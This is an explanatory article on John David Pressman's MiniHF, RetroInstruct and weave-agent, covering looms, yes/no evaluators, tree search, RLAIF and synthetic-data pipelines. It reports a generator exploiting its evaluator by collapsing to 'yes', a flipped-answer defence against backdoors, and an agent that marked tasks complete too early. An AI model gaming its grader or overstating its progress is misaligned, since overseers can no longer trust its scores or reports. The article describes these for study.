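# MiniHF, RetroInstruct and weave-agent: John David Pressman's open tools for base models

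## MiniHF: turning a prompt into a trained model

MiniHF, RetroInstruct and weave-agent are three open-source projects by John David Pressman, a developer known on GitHub as JD-P. They grew out of his work with base models, which are language models with no training beyond predicting text. MiniHF came first, in 2023. It lets users write with a language model on their own hardware and tune the model on the results. RetroInstruct, which followed, is a royalty-free collection of examples for training models to follow instructions. By May 2024 Pressman had written a specification for weave-agent, an agent that acts by writing Python and uses MiniHF's search method to decide what to write. All three projects apply the same idea of working out which documents a model should have learned from, producing them, and training the model on them.

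### Base models and looms

Every large language model starts as a base model. In pretraining, a developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a network and adjusts it to predict each next one. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* describes the result as "a glorified autocomplete model". In its example, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the text "The president of the United States in 2006 was" and continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida in the same year, then a senator from Arizona. The model produces the answer only as part of continuing the text. A later stage, post-training, turns a base model into a chat assistant by teaching it to reply to a user and stop.

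Because a base model's text wanders, people who write with one usually generate several continuations and choose among them. A loom is an interface for doing this. It keeps all the continuations and lets the writer continue from any of them, so a session becomes a tree of alternative texts. The name comes from Loom, a tool by the pseudonymous researcher Janus. OpenLoom's *Standard for Loom Interfaces*, a proposed file format for sharing such trees, credits the idea to a February 2021 paper by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell.

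One reason to go to this trouble instead of using a chat assistant is variety. OpenLoom's term for a model that gives much the same response each time to the same prompt is "collapsed", and a loom makes this easy to spot. A novelist choosing between ten continuations gets little from ten near-copies. Others object to chat assistants on principle. Nous Research's *The Instruct Monomyth*, an essay from a group that trains open models, mocks the assistant's stock greeting as "One voice through the ages" and calls for base models and better search. The essay is a manifesto and compares no outputs, so it is better evidence of the attitude than of any difference in quality. Pressman's own, more practical reason is that a base model will continue any kind of document, including kinds that nobody has written yet.

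### Literature simulators

In *MiniHF*, Pressman calls language models "literature simulators" because of how they learn. Early in training, he suggests, a network probably does learn which words tend to occur together. But some details of a text are so hard to guess from correlation alone that learning the meaning becomes easier, and the dataset is too big to memorise. The network therefore learns to infer the rest of a document from the part in front of it. A prompt is the opening of a document that may not exist, and the output is the model's estimate of how that document would continue.

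Pressman offers this account as an argument against the view that language models only rearrange phrases, but he mostly asserts his position. He calls that view absurd to anyone who has used ChatGPT in good faith for ten minutes, which won't persuade someone who holds it. His method requires only that a model will continue a fake autobiography, or the printed output of software that was never built, as readily as the real thing, so it doesn't depend on his winning the dispute.

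Prompting then means imagining the right document. If a writer asks a base model for harsh criticism of an essay, it may produce a page of other people's requests for criticism. Opening a referee's report, with a journal's name at the top and "Major concerns" as the first heading, will probably work better, because criticism follows that heading in such documents. But the model can only imitate what it has seen, so if referee's reports are rare in its training data, the imitation will be weak. Pressman asks, "Why not make those documents real?" He wants the user to write them and train the model on them. In December 2022 he had put the idea more wildly: "your prompt needs to be so big it's its own finetune". A finetune is a model given further training on chosen text. Unlike a prompt, that text takes up no room in the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can read at once.

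Pressman derives MiniHF's main features from this. The tool must be able to train on the user's documents and collect the user's feedback on what the model produces. It must also get good results from a small amount of writing, for instance by using a reward model (a model that scores text) to find the passages in a larger corpus that are most like it.

### Branching, choosing and tuning the generator

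The user works in a web page connected to a model on their own machine or on a rented graphics card. They write an opening, branch it into several chains of continuations and pick the best. The models were those of the time, such as StableLM, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX 20B, OpenLlama and Falcon 40B. Pressman concedes that such models had found little use outside research because their output was usually too poor, but he argues that sampling involves chance, so a weak model sometimes gets things right. If one continuation in ten is good, a batch of 16 independent ones has about an 81% chance of containing at least one good one, though someone still has to find it.

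MiniHF can export these sessions as files. The dataset for the next step is a zip archive of these files or of ordinary text files. For a new kind of document, Pressman suggests writing the first drafts by hand and tuning the model on them before writing with it. An untuned model may not suit the user's style, and picking through its attempts can take longer than writing by hand.

The user then tunes the generator, the part of the system that writes. MiniHF does this with a LoRA, a small set of added weights that adapts a large model while the original weights stay fixed. In the usual design, the model computes with W + BA in place of each large weight matrix W, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Training changes only B and A. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the narrow side of B and A is 8, the pair holds 65,536, less than half a percent as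 many. Training therefore takes much less memory, and one base model can carry several LoRAs for different jobs.

A model trained repeatedly on the same few hundred pages can overfit, memorising them and reproducing the user's sentences instead of writing new ones in the same style. To reduce this risk, MiniHF adds general pretraining text from RedPajama, an open corpus, when the dataset is under about 10 megabytes. The model then has to keep predicting ordinary prose while it learns the new style. The RLHF Book equates a trillion tokens with three to five terabytes of text, so 10 megabytes is two or three million tokens, or around twenty novels. Nearly everyone who tunes MiniHF on their own work will therefore get the added text, which will presumably dilute the influence of a very small dataset.

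### Scoring text with yes/no questions

MiniHF's second LoRA is the evaluator, a reward model that chooses between branches for the user. Pressman first built it as a reward head, a small component that learned from human ratings to score text using the internal representations of the model Pythia-1B. Users had to supply many ratings before the scores steered the generator usefully. He replaced it with a logit evaluator, which asks a language model a yes/no question and measures how probable "yes" and "no" are as the next word, so users can change the goal by rewriting the question.

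His sample question asks whether a response makes a story such that it "is becoming or has become a wedding party". Instructions come first: answer only yes or no, answer no if the text is not a story, answer no if the question looks like a trick. The prompt and the response follow between markers, and the question comes last. The score is

**score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))**

The division is needed because a model always gives some probability to other words. If "yes" gets 0.30, "no" gets 0.10 and all other words share the remaining 0.60, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Pressman refers to the relative log odds of the two words, log(P(yes)/P(no)), which always ranks answers the same way as this score.

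One question rarely covers everything a writer wants, so MiniHF accepts a constitution, here a list of principles written as weighted yes/no questions. *RetroInstruct* reprints parts of a sample constitution for Hermes, a character who thinks aloud in several named voices. One question, with a weight of 1.0, is whether the response shows Hermes's scholarship and wisdom. Another, with a weight of 0.7, is whether Hermes keeps the unruly voices under control. The table applies these two questions to two branches, using invented probabilities and, for simplicity, a weighted average.

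| | Scholarship (weight 1.0) | Control of voices (weight 0.7) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75 | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 0.30 | (0.75 + 0.21) / 1.7 = 0.56 |
| Branch B | 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.16) = 0.60 | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90 | (0.60 + 0.63) / 1.7 = 0.72 |

Branch A is more learned, but B wins because its voices are better behaved. With these numbers, A would win only if the second weight fell below 0.25. The weights are therefore part of the user's instructions, though the method includes no guidance on how to set them.

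Pressman lists tuning both the generator and evaluator LoRAs on the user's own data among MiniHF's features, but explains that the evaluator could not yet use that data and had to learn from bulk pretraining text. A user's choices between branches could therefore change how the generator wrote, but the user could influence the evaluator's scores only through the wording of the questions.

### Weave

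With an automatic score, the program can do the branching by itself. MiniHF's search algorithm, Weave, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a family of methods best known from programs that play Go. It repeatedly selects a promising branch of text, extends it with new continuations, scores them, and passes their scores back up the tree to the branches they grew from.

Passing scores back up the tree makes long texts possible. An evaluator has a limited context window and cannot read a long branch in full, so Pressman estimates a branch's worth from the scores of its parts, for example by averaging them, and passes that estimate back. In the table's example, branch B scored 0.72 and branch A scored 0.56. With more invented numbers, two continuations of B score 0.40 and 0.44, and two continuations of A score 0.80 and 0.76. Averaging each branch with its continuations gives 0.52 for B and 0.71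 for A, so the search would now favour A, which a writer who picked the best option at every step would have missed.

How far the search looks depends on how much computation the user allows. In the version that weave-agent calls, Pressman (2024) lets the user set both this budget and the number of branches to keep. *LiteSearch*, a 2025 paper on tree search for mathematics, reports that such methods often need more than ten times the computation of greedy decoding, where the model takes the most likely next word each time. On a single graphics card, that turns a wait of seconds into one of minutes, which is a reason to want the benefits of search without having to run it.

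### Training on the scores, and the collapse to "yes"

MiniHF's last step is to train the generator on the evaluator's scores, so that it writes high-scoring text on the first attempt. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the scores come from another model instead of a person. The user supplies a constitution and a set of prompts. As Pressman describes the loop, the program takes a prompt, generates a response of 128 to 256 tokens, uses the evaluator to score the response on the constitution's questions, and updates the generator on those tokens to make high-scoring text more likely. Users can first tune the generator on their own documents to bring it closer to what they want, but Pressman treats this as optional and allows RLAIF on an untouched base model.

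The generator and evaluator are two LoRAs on the same base model, which Pressman describes as letting it hold "two perspectives" at once. During RLAIF, MiniHF updates only the generator and freezes the evaluator to prevent a feedback loop. If both changed, a drift in the generator's writing could shift the evaluator's standards the same way. The drifted text would then score higher, and the next update would push the generator further in that direction, so scores would rise while the constitution had less and less influence on them.

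Even with a frozen evaluator, Pressman warns, RLAIF tuning "is still not robust", and a model that trains for too long converges on saying "yes". He doesn't explain the cause in detail, but the form of the test suggests one. The evaluator is a text predictor, and its score is the probability that the next word is "yes". A response full of yeses makes another "yes" more likely because text tends to continue as it began. Freezing the evaluator doesn't remove this weakness, and thousands of updates toward higher scores will eventually lead the generator to exploit it. Instructions to answer no to trick questions help only as far as the evaluator follows them. MiniHF's sample command also penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the generator's predictions have moved from their starting point. That should slow the convergence on "yes", though by Pressman's account it still happens in long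 runs.

In 2023 the remedy was to stop training early, and Pressman left a proper solution to future releases. His later *Weave Agent Specification* proposes randomly flipping whether "yes" or "no" counts as the good answer. He meant this as a defence against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model through its training data. It would plausibly help here too, since a generator that made "yes" more likely on every question would lose on half of them what it gained on the other half.

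### Does a loom lead to RLAIF?

Pressman argues that each part of MiniHF leads to the next. Any program that samples text can sample it several times, so generating batches and discarding the failures will always be worthwhile, and writing tools will come to resemble looms. Sorting branches by hand is tiring, so users will want to delegate their judgment to a reward model, which turns the loom into a tree search. Once a reward model is scoring branches against written questions, training on the scores takes little more work and turns the tree search into RLAIF.

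The first step is hard to dispute, but the second depends on what the user wants. Pressman sees managing branches as a heavy mental burden and unintuitive. OpenLoom describes the same activity as a "high-bandwidth & low-effort" way of steering a model. Both can be right, for different people. Someone who needs a thousand acceptable examples will gladly automate the choosing, but for someone writing a story, choosing may be most of the pleasure, and their preferences may not fit into yes/no questions.

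The third step is the weakest, and MiniHF's failure is the best evidence against it. An evaluator can be good enough for search but not for RLAIF. Search uses the evaluator to pick among texts that the generator would have written anyway, most of which are reasonable, while RLAIF uses the same scores to change what the generator writes. An evaluator's odd preference for the word "yes" does little harm in search, where hardly any branch is full of yeses, but it ruins the model once training has made such branches common.

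Pressman also defends the idea of a model that learns from its own judgments. He argues that people pick up each other's preferences largely without instruction. They learn to recognise feelings, model what others find good or bad, such as stubbing a toe, and ground that model in their own experience of pain or anger. A language model has absorbed a great deal about human values from text, so it makes sense to use this knowledge rather than build a reward model from scratch. The comparison works well for recognising feelings and modelling preferences, but less well for grounding, because a text-only evaluator has no body with which to feel pain.

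Pressman acknowledges that other researchers were converging on similar designs. Weave resembles Tree of Thoughts, a method by Yao and colleagues that also searches over branches of text and can score them by the probabilities of yes and no. That work cites an earlier method by Xie and colleagues in which a model evaluates its own reasoning as it goes. MiniHF's developers had read neither when they designed Weave. Pressman credits Anthropic's Constitutional AI as the blueprint for the training stage. In Constitutional AI, a model ranks responses by how well they satisfy a written principle. MiniHF scores each response separately, so one set of questions can serve both the search and the training.

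Within about a year, Pressman had concluded that the final step, RLAIF, was essentially a way of making training data, and a poor one for most of his purposes.

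## RetroInstruct: building training data by working backwards from good answers

RetroInstruct began when Pressman reconsidered RLAIF. If a program saves every text that a model learns from during an RLAIF run, a developer can later repeat the updates on a fresh copy of the model without generating anything. Repeating them takes little computation, because the vast majority of a run's computation goes into generating and grading text. In the project's README, Pressman concludes that RLAIF is "fundamentally a synthetic data method". Synthetic data is training text that programs or models wholly or partly produce. The Interconnects essay *Synthetic data* puts Anthropic's Constitutional AI in the same category. Pressman reasons that if a developer is going to produce a corpus anyway, it makes sense to design a good one, which people can read before training and reuse on other models.

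RLAIF has the advantage of learning online, so each update can build on the one before, but Pressman found that most of his tasks didn't need this. His example is the Morpheus format, as he later called the many-voiced Hermes dialogue in MiniHF's sample constitution. Under RLAIF, a model that barely knows the format has to learn it from short, unguided attempts and a vague question about whether they follow it. He writes that training on such attempts amplifies the model's already poor understanding of what he wants.

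RLAIF can also reinforce only behaviour that appears in its samples. If a model does the right thing once in 100,000 responses, a run of 10,000 responses has about a 90% chance of containing no example to reward. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem by starting from models they had already tuned on instructions.

Pressman wanted RetroInstruct to provide such a starting point without the problems of the usual method. Developers of open models typically got their instruction data by prompting ChatGPT-4 or a similar model, which usually breaks the provider's terms of service and doesn't guarantee correct answers. This method had worked well for OpenHermes, a series of models by Teknium and Nous Research. Pressman took Teknium's success as evidence that good data matters more than reinforcement learning, and he dismissed fancier methods as mostly a way for researchers to show off their intelligence.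 His view of reinforcement learning has held up poorly, since training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, has made it a standard way to produce reasoning models.

His alternative procedure for Morpheus starts with a formal grammar for the format and some strong handwritten examples. Weave extends the examples, using the constitution to steer the search. Pressman would read the results, keep the better ones and adjust the pipeline until its output no longer needed reviewing. He would then generate a large corpus, spot-check random samples and train a model on the corpus. RLAIF is an optional final step.

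### Four kinds of synthetic data

Pressman's guide to synthetic text data, published on the MiniHF website on 13 July 2024, ranks four kinds by reliability: formal verification, backtranslation, rejection sampling with classifiers, and prompting. They differ in the reason a developer has to believe an answer is right.

In formal verification, a program checks each answer with certainty. A model writing proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, might produce 100 worthless ones for every good one. Lean rejects all the failures, so they waste computation but put no errors into the dataset. A parser can likewise reject every document that isn't valid JSON, a common data format, though valid JSON can still contain false statements. Most questions about prose have no test that a program can apply this reliably.

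Backtranslation starts from a known good answer and works backwards to a question or a damaged version of the answer. Given the statement "The sky is blue", a model can easily write the question "What color is the sky?", and the training example then runs from question to answer. For longer texts, a model can summarise a well-written, freely licensed essay into an outline, then summarise the outline into a prompt. The training example reverses this order, going from prompt to outline to essay, although the model that made it only had to summarise. Mistakes also do less damage in this direction, because if the outline misses a point, the example is slightly mismatched but the essay is still good.

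Interconnects notes that back-translation is one of the older uses of synthetic data in language processing. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to instructions by having a lightly tuned model write instructions to fit human-written web documents, then select the best pairs for further training. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) added a step in which a model rewrites the answer using the original document. Models trained on these pairs did better on AlpacaEval, a test of replies to user requests, than models trained on other instruction datasets.

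Rejection sampling with classifiers is for qualities that no program can check. The pipeline generates many outputs and keeps those that pass a judgement, usually from the yes/no evaluator that MiniHF introduced. Pressman makes these judgements more reliable with rubrics, which divide a vague question like "Is this writing good?" into narrower ones. He proposes training the evaluator first on questions with known answers, such as how many characters a text contains or what a grammar library finds in it, in the hope that it will generalise to questions without them. Answers to easier questions can also serve as labels for harder ones. A model that can't detect whether a scene conveys rage may still detect whether someone in it harms or destroys something. Such an act is only a clue to rage, since people also break things by accident. The method therefore needs several clues that don't all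 mislead in the same way.

Prompting comes last because nothing checks the result. The developer asks for a text and accepts what the model writes.

### How much a filter helps

The guide uses a calculation to show why an imperfect classifier is still useful. Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time and an independent classifier is also right 80% of the time. Out of 100 outputs, the classifier accepts 64 of the 80 right ones and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so 64 of the 68 accepted outputs, or 94.1%, are right. (The guide's text has "incorrect" here, but the calculation requires "correct".) A developer who needs 1,000 accepted outputs has to generate about 1,470.

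The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

**odds after filtering = odds before × (share of right outputs accepted / share of wrong outputs accepted)**

The generator's odds of being right are 4 to 1. The classifier accepts right outputs four times as often as wrong ones (0.8 / 0.2), so the odds that an accepted output is right are 16 to 1, or 94.1%. A second, equally good classifier with independent mistakes would raise them to 64 to 1, or 98.5%. Running the same classifier again would add little, because it would mostly repeat its mistakes.

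Independence therefore matters a great deal. If one model both writes and judges, a misconception that leads it to write a false sentence may also lead it to approve that sentence. In the table, the classifier always accepts 80% of right outputs, and only the share of wrong outputs it accepts changes.

| Wrong outputs accepted | All outputs accepted | Accuracy among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
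| 20% | 68% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 74% | 86.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 80.0% |
| 100% | 84% | 76.2% |

In the last row, the filter throws away a fifth of the right answers and keeps every wrong one, so the filtered dataset is less accurate than the generator's raw output. A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. A classifier that always output "yes" would also be correct on 80% of this generator's outputs, but it would filter nothing.

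Language models do show this kind of bias. The publisher Manning, summarising a book chapter on AI feedback, describes human preference data as noisy but not very biased, and synthetic preference data as biased but not very noisy. It lists models' preference for their own writing among the known problems. Asking a model the same question several times will average out noise but not bias. Before trusting the 94.1% figure, a developer would have to check some outputs by hand and measure how often the classifier accepts wrong ones.

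### Following one component: Easy Prose Repair Diffs

Easy Prose Repair Diffs, a published part of RetroInstruct, teaches a model to correct damaged prose. Pressman began by prompting the base version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, with samples of his own writing. This produced about 10,000 short passages, which he ranked using yes/no questions. These first steps use prompting and a classifier, the two least reliable kinds of method.

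In backtranslation, a program damages each passage with between 1 and 10 corruptions and logs each one. In an invented example, it turns "She locked the door and walked to the station" into "She locked the the door and wakled to station". The log records a doubled word, two swapped letters and a missing word. The original sentence is the right correction, so nobody needs to judge what it should be.

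The model learns to answer with a diff, a list of the changes that turn one text into another. Programmers use diffs to record edits to code. For long passages, a diff is usually much shorter than a full rewrite, and a program can check it by applying it and comparing the result with the original. Pressman stored the diffs in three formats. He then used templates to wrap each damaged passage in an instruction, so each example is a request followed by a repair. He used 90% of the examples for training and 10% for testing.

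Pressman found bugs in the pipeline by reading the data. Bugs are easy to miss in a program that damages text on purpose, because its output is supposed to look broken. If the program logged a change it hadn't made, for example, the model would learn to describe errors that weren't there.

The dataset guarantees only that each repair restores the original passage. If Mixtral's passage already contained a clumsy sentence or a false claim, the model learns to restore that too. The errors are also mechanical, as the word "Easy" in the dataset's name suggests. A model could become very good at undoing typos inserted by a program and remain poor at fixing a muddled paragraph that has no saved original.

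### Word parts and rubrics

Another component uses backtranslation because Pressman noticed that Mixtral was better at breaking a word into component concepts than at guessing a word from a list of components. He had Mixtral break words into components, then reversed the results to train on the harder task. He calls this a "free lunch", reasoning that language models that learn a connection in one direction don't reliably learn it in the other.

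One component, made for Weave's evaluator, contains grading rubrics. Pressman prompted a model by hand to collect 128 topics, then had it write a central question for each topic, a rubric for each question, and a prompt that could have led to the rubric. A template joins the pieces. He says a model asked to do all this in one pass would fail much more often. Later work suggests rubrics are worth the effort at a larger scale. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a large set of generated rubrics to train Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, which then scored 69.3 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, above OpenAI's GPT-5.

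Pressman says RetroInstruct as a whole is unfinished. To keep it royalty-free, he uses public-domain text, programs, and models he can run without accepting a chatbot company's terms.

### Does training on model output make models worse?

All of this depends on training models with text that models wrote, which many researchers have warned against. They fear model collapse, in which models lose rare cases over successive generations, their output narrows, and they eventually become useless. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews both sides of the debate, citing a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, and an assessment that many of the catastrophic results come from unrealistic training setups. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model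 as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data, so a model can meet this definition while still improving.

Pressman imagines a sceptic asking how a model can learn from its own outputs, since it must already know whatever it writes. Pressman replies that a model can do more inside a tree search or an agent loop than by raw sampling, especially if it can check its work with tools and search engines. Training on the results lets it do the same things without the search.

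He also argues that prompts carry knowledge from the people who write them. If a string of random bytes somehow made a model solve algebra problems it normally can't, a developer could collect the solutions and train the model to produce them after a plain request. The model would then get better at algebra. A careful prompt has a smaller effect of the same kind, so much of what the model learns comes from the prompt's author.

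Finally, he replies that errors cascade only if sampling adds more of them than the checks remove. Lean is the ideal case because its checks reject anything false.

The best recent evidence supports this last reply over a few rounds of training, but not indefinitely. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. Without a filter, the images degraded badly. With a filter that kept the most realistic tenth, they became sharper, scoring 21.17 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. When the filter was trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

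The same team had SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, write news summaries and retrain on the best eighth of them for 15 rounds. Its scores rose and then levelled off, while a version retrained without the filter stayed near its starting score. In both experiments the filter used information that the generator didn't have. One filter had been trained on more real images, and the other compared each summary with one written by a person. The results are therefore better evidence for filtering with proof assistants and search engines, which are Pressman's examples, than for having a model judge its own prose.

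Yi and colleagues also explain mathematically why the gains end. They model training as linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of unknown numbers, and the filter accepts only data that fit its own estimate of them. With enough data in each round, retraining draws the model's estimate towards the filter's. If the filter's estimate is slightly wrong, the model improves at first because filtering removes random error, but it ends up with the filter's errors. RetroInstruct is less exposed to this than a self-training loop, since Mixtral wrote most of its text and other models can train on it in a single round. The risk would grow if developers repeatedly trained the evaluator on its own labels, as Pressman's plans for bootstrapping allow.

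Even a perfect filter has limits. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a similar regression problem with a filter that compares each answer with the true one and accepts any within a chosen distance. When training updates only some of the model's parameters, making the filter stricter can first reduce the error and then increase it, partly because fewer examples pass. And when the model's own errors are large compared with the randomness in its sampling, the filter mostly accepts cases that the model already handles well. Pressman's example of the 100 junk proofs doesn't account for this problem. If a model can prove only easy theorems, Lean will accept only proofs of easy theorems, and training on them may improve the model little even though every proof is correct.

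The kind of synthetic text also matters. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on natural web text, on web text that a model had rephrased, and on textbooks that a model had written from scratch. Rephrased text alone worked about as well as natural text. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss (prediction error) 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Textbooks alone gave notably worse results, in a pattern that resembles model collapse. A mixture with two-thirds textbooks was also worse than natural text, but one with one-third textbooks overtook natural text after about 20 billion tokens.

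This broadly fits Pressman's ranking, since rephrasing, like backtranslation, starts from an existing document, while the textbooks are closer to plain prompting. But the experiments tested pretraining in a single round, and instruction tuning uses far less data for a narrower purpose. Kang and colleagues also found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better training text, which is at least consistent with Pressman's view that much of the knowledge comes from outside the generator.

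### The same idea at a billion examples

*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) is the largest test of this approach. It turned real users' questions and requests into about 18 million templates by replacing the specific details with blanks. A search model matches each web document with templates that the document could answer. Another model fills in the blanks and picks out an answer, at least 80% of which must be copied from the document. A judge model scores each pair of instruction and answer from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps those that score 4 or more. This produced about 1.08 billion instructions from one web corpus of about 300 billion tokens, roughly 100,000 times the number of passages in Easy Prose Repair Diffs.

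Patel and colleagues then trained models of 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on equal numbers of tokens. On MixEval, a set of benchmark questions chosen to track human judgements, the model trained on their data scored 33.0%, against 24.0% for one trained on the original documents. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the other model had not been trained to answer instructions. A model trained on the strongest rival dataset, which also consisted of questions and answers, scored 27.1%, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about six points. Removing the judge made the results worse overall.

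FineInstructions depends on answers that people have already written, so it can't do everything Pressman wants. Few web pages contain a damaged passage followed by a diff that repairs it, and fewer still contain a dialogue in the Morpheus format. Producing such documents requires a pipeline like Pressman's, whose value is harder to judge because there appears to be no published measurement of a model trained on RetroInstruct. A simple first test would be to give a trained model the damaged passages from the prose-repair examples that Pressman held back, apply the diffs it writes, and count how many of the originals are restored.

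## weave-agent: an agent that acts by writing Python and checks its own work

An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and receives their results until it finishes a task. The example task in Pressman's weave-agent specification, which he last edited in May 2024, is making a new RetroInstruct component.

### Planning by predicted success

In Pressman's design, a plan is a stack of items. Each item has an expectation (what the agent should observe if the step works), an action, and some yes/no questions called evaluations. Before acting, the agent uses a logit evaluator, as in MiniHF, to predict whether the stack would make the evaluations pass. If the plan looks likely to fail, the model diagnoses the fault and inserts or changes an item. It repeats this until it predicts that the plan will succeed.

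The example goal is a royalty-free dataset, built by backtranslation, that teaches models to draw ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters). The goal is itself an item, with no action and nine evaluations. A command can settle some of these, such as whether the training file is valid JSON. Others need judgement, such as whether the source of the art respects copyright law. Unlike the rest, the question of whether the collection method would exceed a budget of $1,000 should be answered "no", but the item has no field to record that.

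In the first round the stack is empty, so the model predicts failure and gives the lack of a starting point as the reason. It then inserts an item at position 0. The item's expectation is to have a project directory, its action is to create one, and its two evaluations check whether the directory exists and whether it matches the plan. The next round would ask the nine questions about this one-item stack, which would presumably fail again because it contains no art.

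Pressman suggests combining the answers with "some update rule like Bayes theorem" but doesn't choose one. The choice affects when planning stops. If the model gave each of the nine right answers a probability of 0.9, and the answers were independent, the chance of getting all nine would be only 0.39. In practice the answers overlap, since a file that is valid JSON must also exist, but a strict planner could still keep adding steps for a long time.

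Once the plan passes, the agent carries it out, running each step's evaluations on real output before starting the next step. If an expectation fails, the agent returns to the planner. Pressman wants expectations written down because he thinks neural networks are better at judging whether two things match than at noticing problems unprompted. The planning loop edits a plan until the model approves it, so it could settle on one that only sounds convincing. Checking real output also helps protect against this.

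### One tick

By 23 December 2024 Pressman had working code that no longer used the stack. The agent's history is now one long Python file, which opens with the agent's source code and a short demonstration of the task. The model then adds one block at a time. Its context always includes the two opening blocks and the latest 60. The program also indexes blocks so the agent can search for old ones by keyword.

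One cycle is called a tick, and it runs in this order:

1. The program runs the agent's observation functions, such as one that fetches a game board. It then adds a reminder of the task, with the time left and the current results of its tests, followed by what the functions returned.
2. The model writes an orientation in the Morpheus format. A persona called Expectation begins by comparing the last result with what the agent expected. Others propose hypotheses, reason from principles or point to evidence, and Conclusion lists the next steps.
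3. The model writes an action as a Python function, and the program runs it. If it crashes, the model sees the error and gets up to two more attempts.
4. The model writes an expectation, describing what success and failure would look like.
5. The model can add or remove observation functions for the next tick.
6. The model writes an evaluation, a function that tests whether the action worked. Ordinary code can check whether a file exists, and a logit evaluator can judge whether a piece of writing flows well.
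7. The program runs this evaluation and the task's own tests, then adds a table of outcomes.

In the specification the expectation comes before the action, but here it comes after the action has run. The model normally doesn't see the result until the outcome table, so the expectation is still a prediction, but it comes too late to stop a bad action.

### Why Python instead of tool calls

Many agents act through tool calls, in which the model picks a function from a fixed list and fills in its arguments. Pressman gives several reasons for having the model write programs instead. A program can combine several actions into one coherent sequence, so the model is less likely to get stuck on small details. Models have also trained on a lot of code but very little on any particular agent's interface. Finally, Python libraries already exist for almost anything a program can control through text.

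His fourth reason is that a text predictor may respond to a long story or web page by continuing it. Pressman describes the Python file as what Janus, the researcher behind Loom, would call a "diegetic interface", roughly one that is part of the world of the text. A block can contain anything, but the code around it reminds the model that it has a point of view outside what it is reading.

Pressman calls weave-agent basically a version of ReAct, a pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. He credits the idea of using general programs as actions to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Cradle, which operates software by writing keyboard and mouse input as code. He added easy access to logit evaluators and a prompt to check each action before moving on.

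This freedom is risky because the program runs actions inside its own process, where badly written code can damage the agent itself. Pressman included an error message for when the agent has corrupted its own task records.

### How much search each block gets

Weave, MiniHF's tree search, chooses the text of each block by scoring candidates with a question written for that type of block. For an orientation block, the question is whether the text is a well-reasoned discussion that identifies the main features of the problem and ends with a reasonable solution. Pressman's main program only passes the settings to the search code, so the table's descriptions of them are partly inferred from their names.

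| Setting | Most blocks | Orientation | What it appears to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 256 | 256 | Length of each continuation |
| Budget | 72 | 288 | Continuations in the whole search |
| Round budget | 24 | 96 | Continuations in one round |
| Expansions | 16 | 32 | Continuations grown from a branch at once |
| Beam width | 1 | 1 | Branches kept after a round |
| Maximum lookahead | 3 | 3 | Levels explored beyond the kept branch |
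| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.2 | Randomness, in the choice of either words or branches |

Both budgets allow three rounds. If every continuation ran to full length, an ordinary block would use about 18,000 tokens and an orientation about 74,000. Pressman therefore allots about four times as much search to deciding what to do as to writing the code that does it. With a beam width of 1, the search keeps only one branch after each round, so it can't return to a runner-up that would have turned out better.

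### From a task board to a tree of subagents

Earlier versions tracked work on a kanban board, a list of task cards that the agent was supposed to keep up to date. Pressman found that the agent did not update it unless prompted, so he added a stage for managing tasks to every cycle, before the action. This stage had no fixed structure, and the agent could get stuck in it, trying to resolve the same task over and over. The agent also tended to mark tasks as complete too early, so Pressman required tests, which made it harder for the agent to set tasks for itself. When a task was blocked, the agent had to work out for itself how to return to the larger task.

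Pressman got the idea for the replacement from watching the agent fail. It had tried to write an action that called several subroutines, but it ran out of space, and the subroutines didn't exist. He thought the strategy looked good and asked how the program could support it. He realised that if the agent no longer changed its goal partway through a task, a task would work much like a function call.

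In the new design, an agent can create subagents, which can create their own. Each gets a description, a time budget in minutes, a required format for its result, and tests. In an invented example, an agent building the ASCII art dataset gives a subagent 40 minutes to collect public-domain drawings and requires it to return a folder name and a count. The format check would reject a result with no count, and a test could count the files to confirm the number. Pressman advises delegating until each task needs only a few actions, and leaving spare time because some subagents will fail.

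The idea suits a model trained on code, since programmers routinely divide problems into functions. But in the December code, the method that returns a subagent's result uses a variable that the program never defines, so calling it would cause an error. The January 2025 version contains the same lines.

### A game of tic-tac-toe

Pressman's December file includes a recorded run in which weave-agent played tic-tac-toe against a simple program. The demonstration took the centre square, and the agent had six hours to win. It won in under 22 minutes, on its fourth tick, without creating any further subagents.

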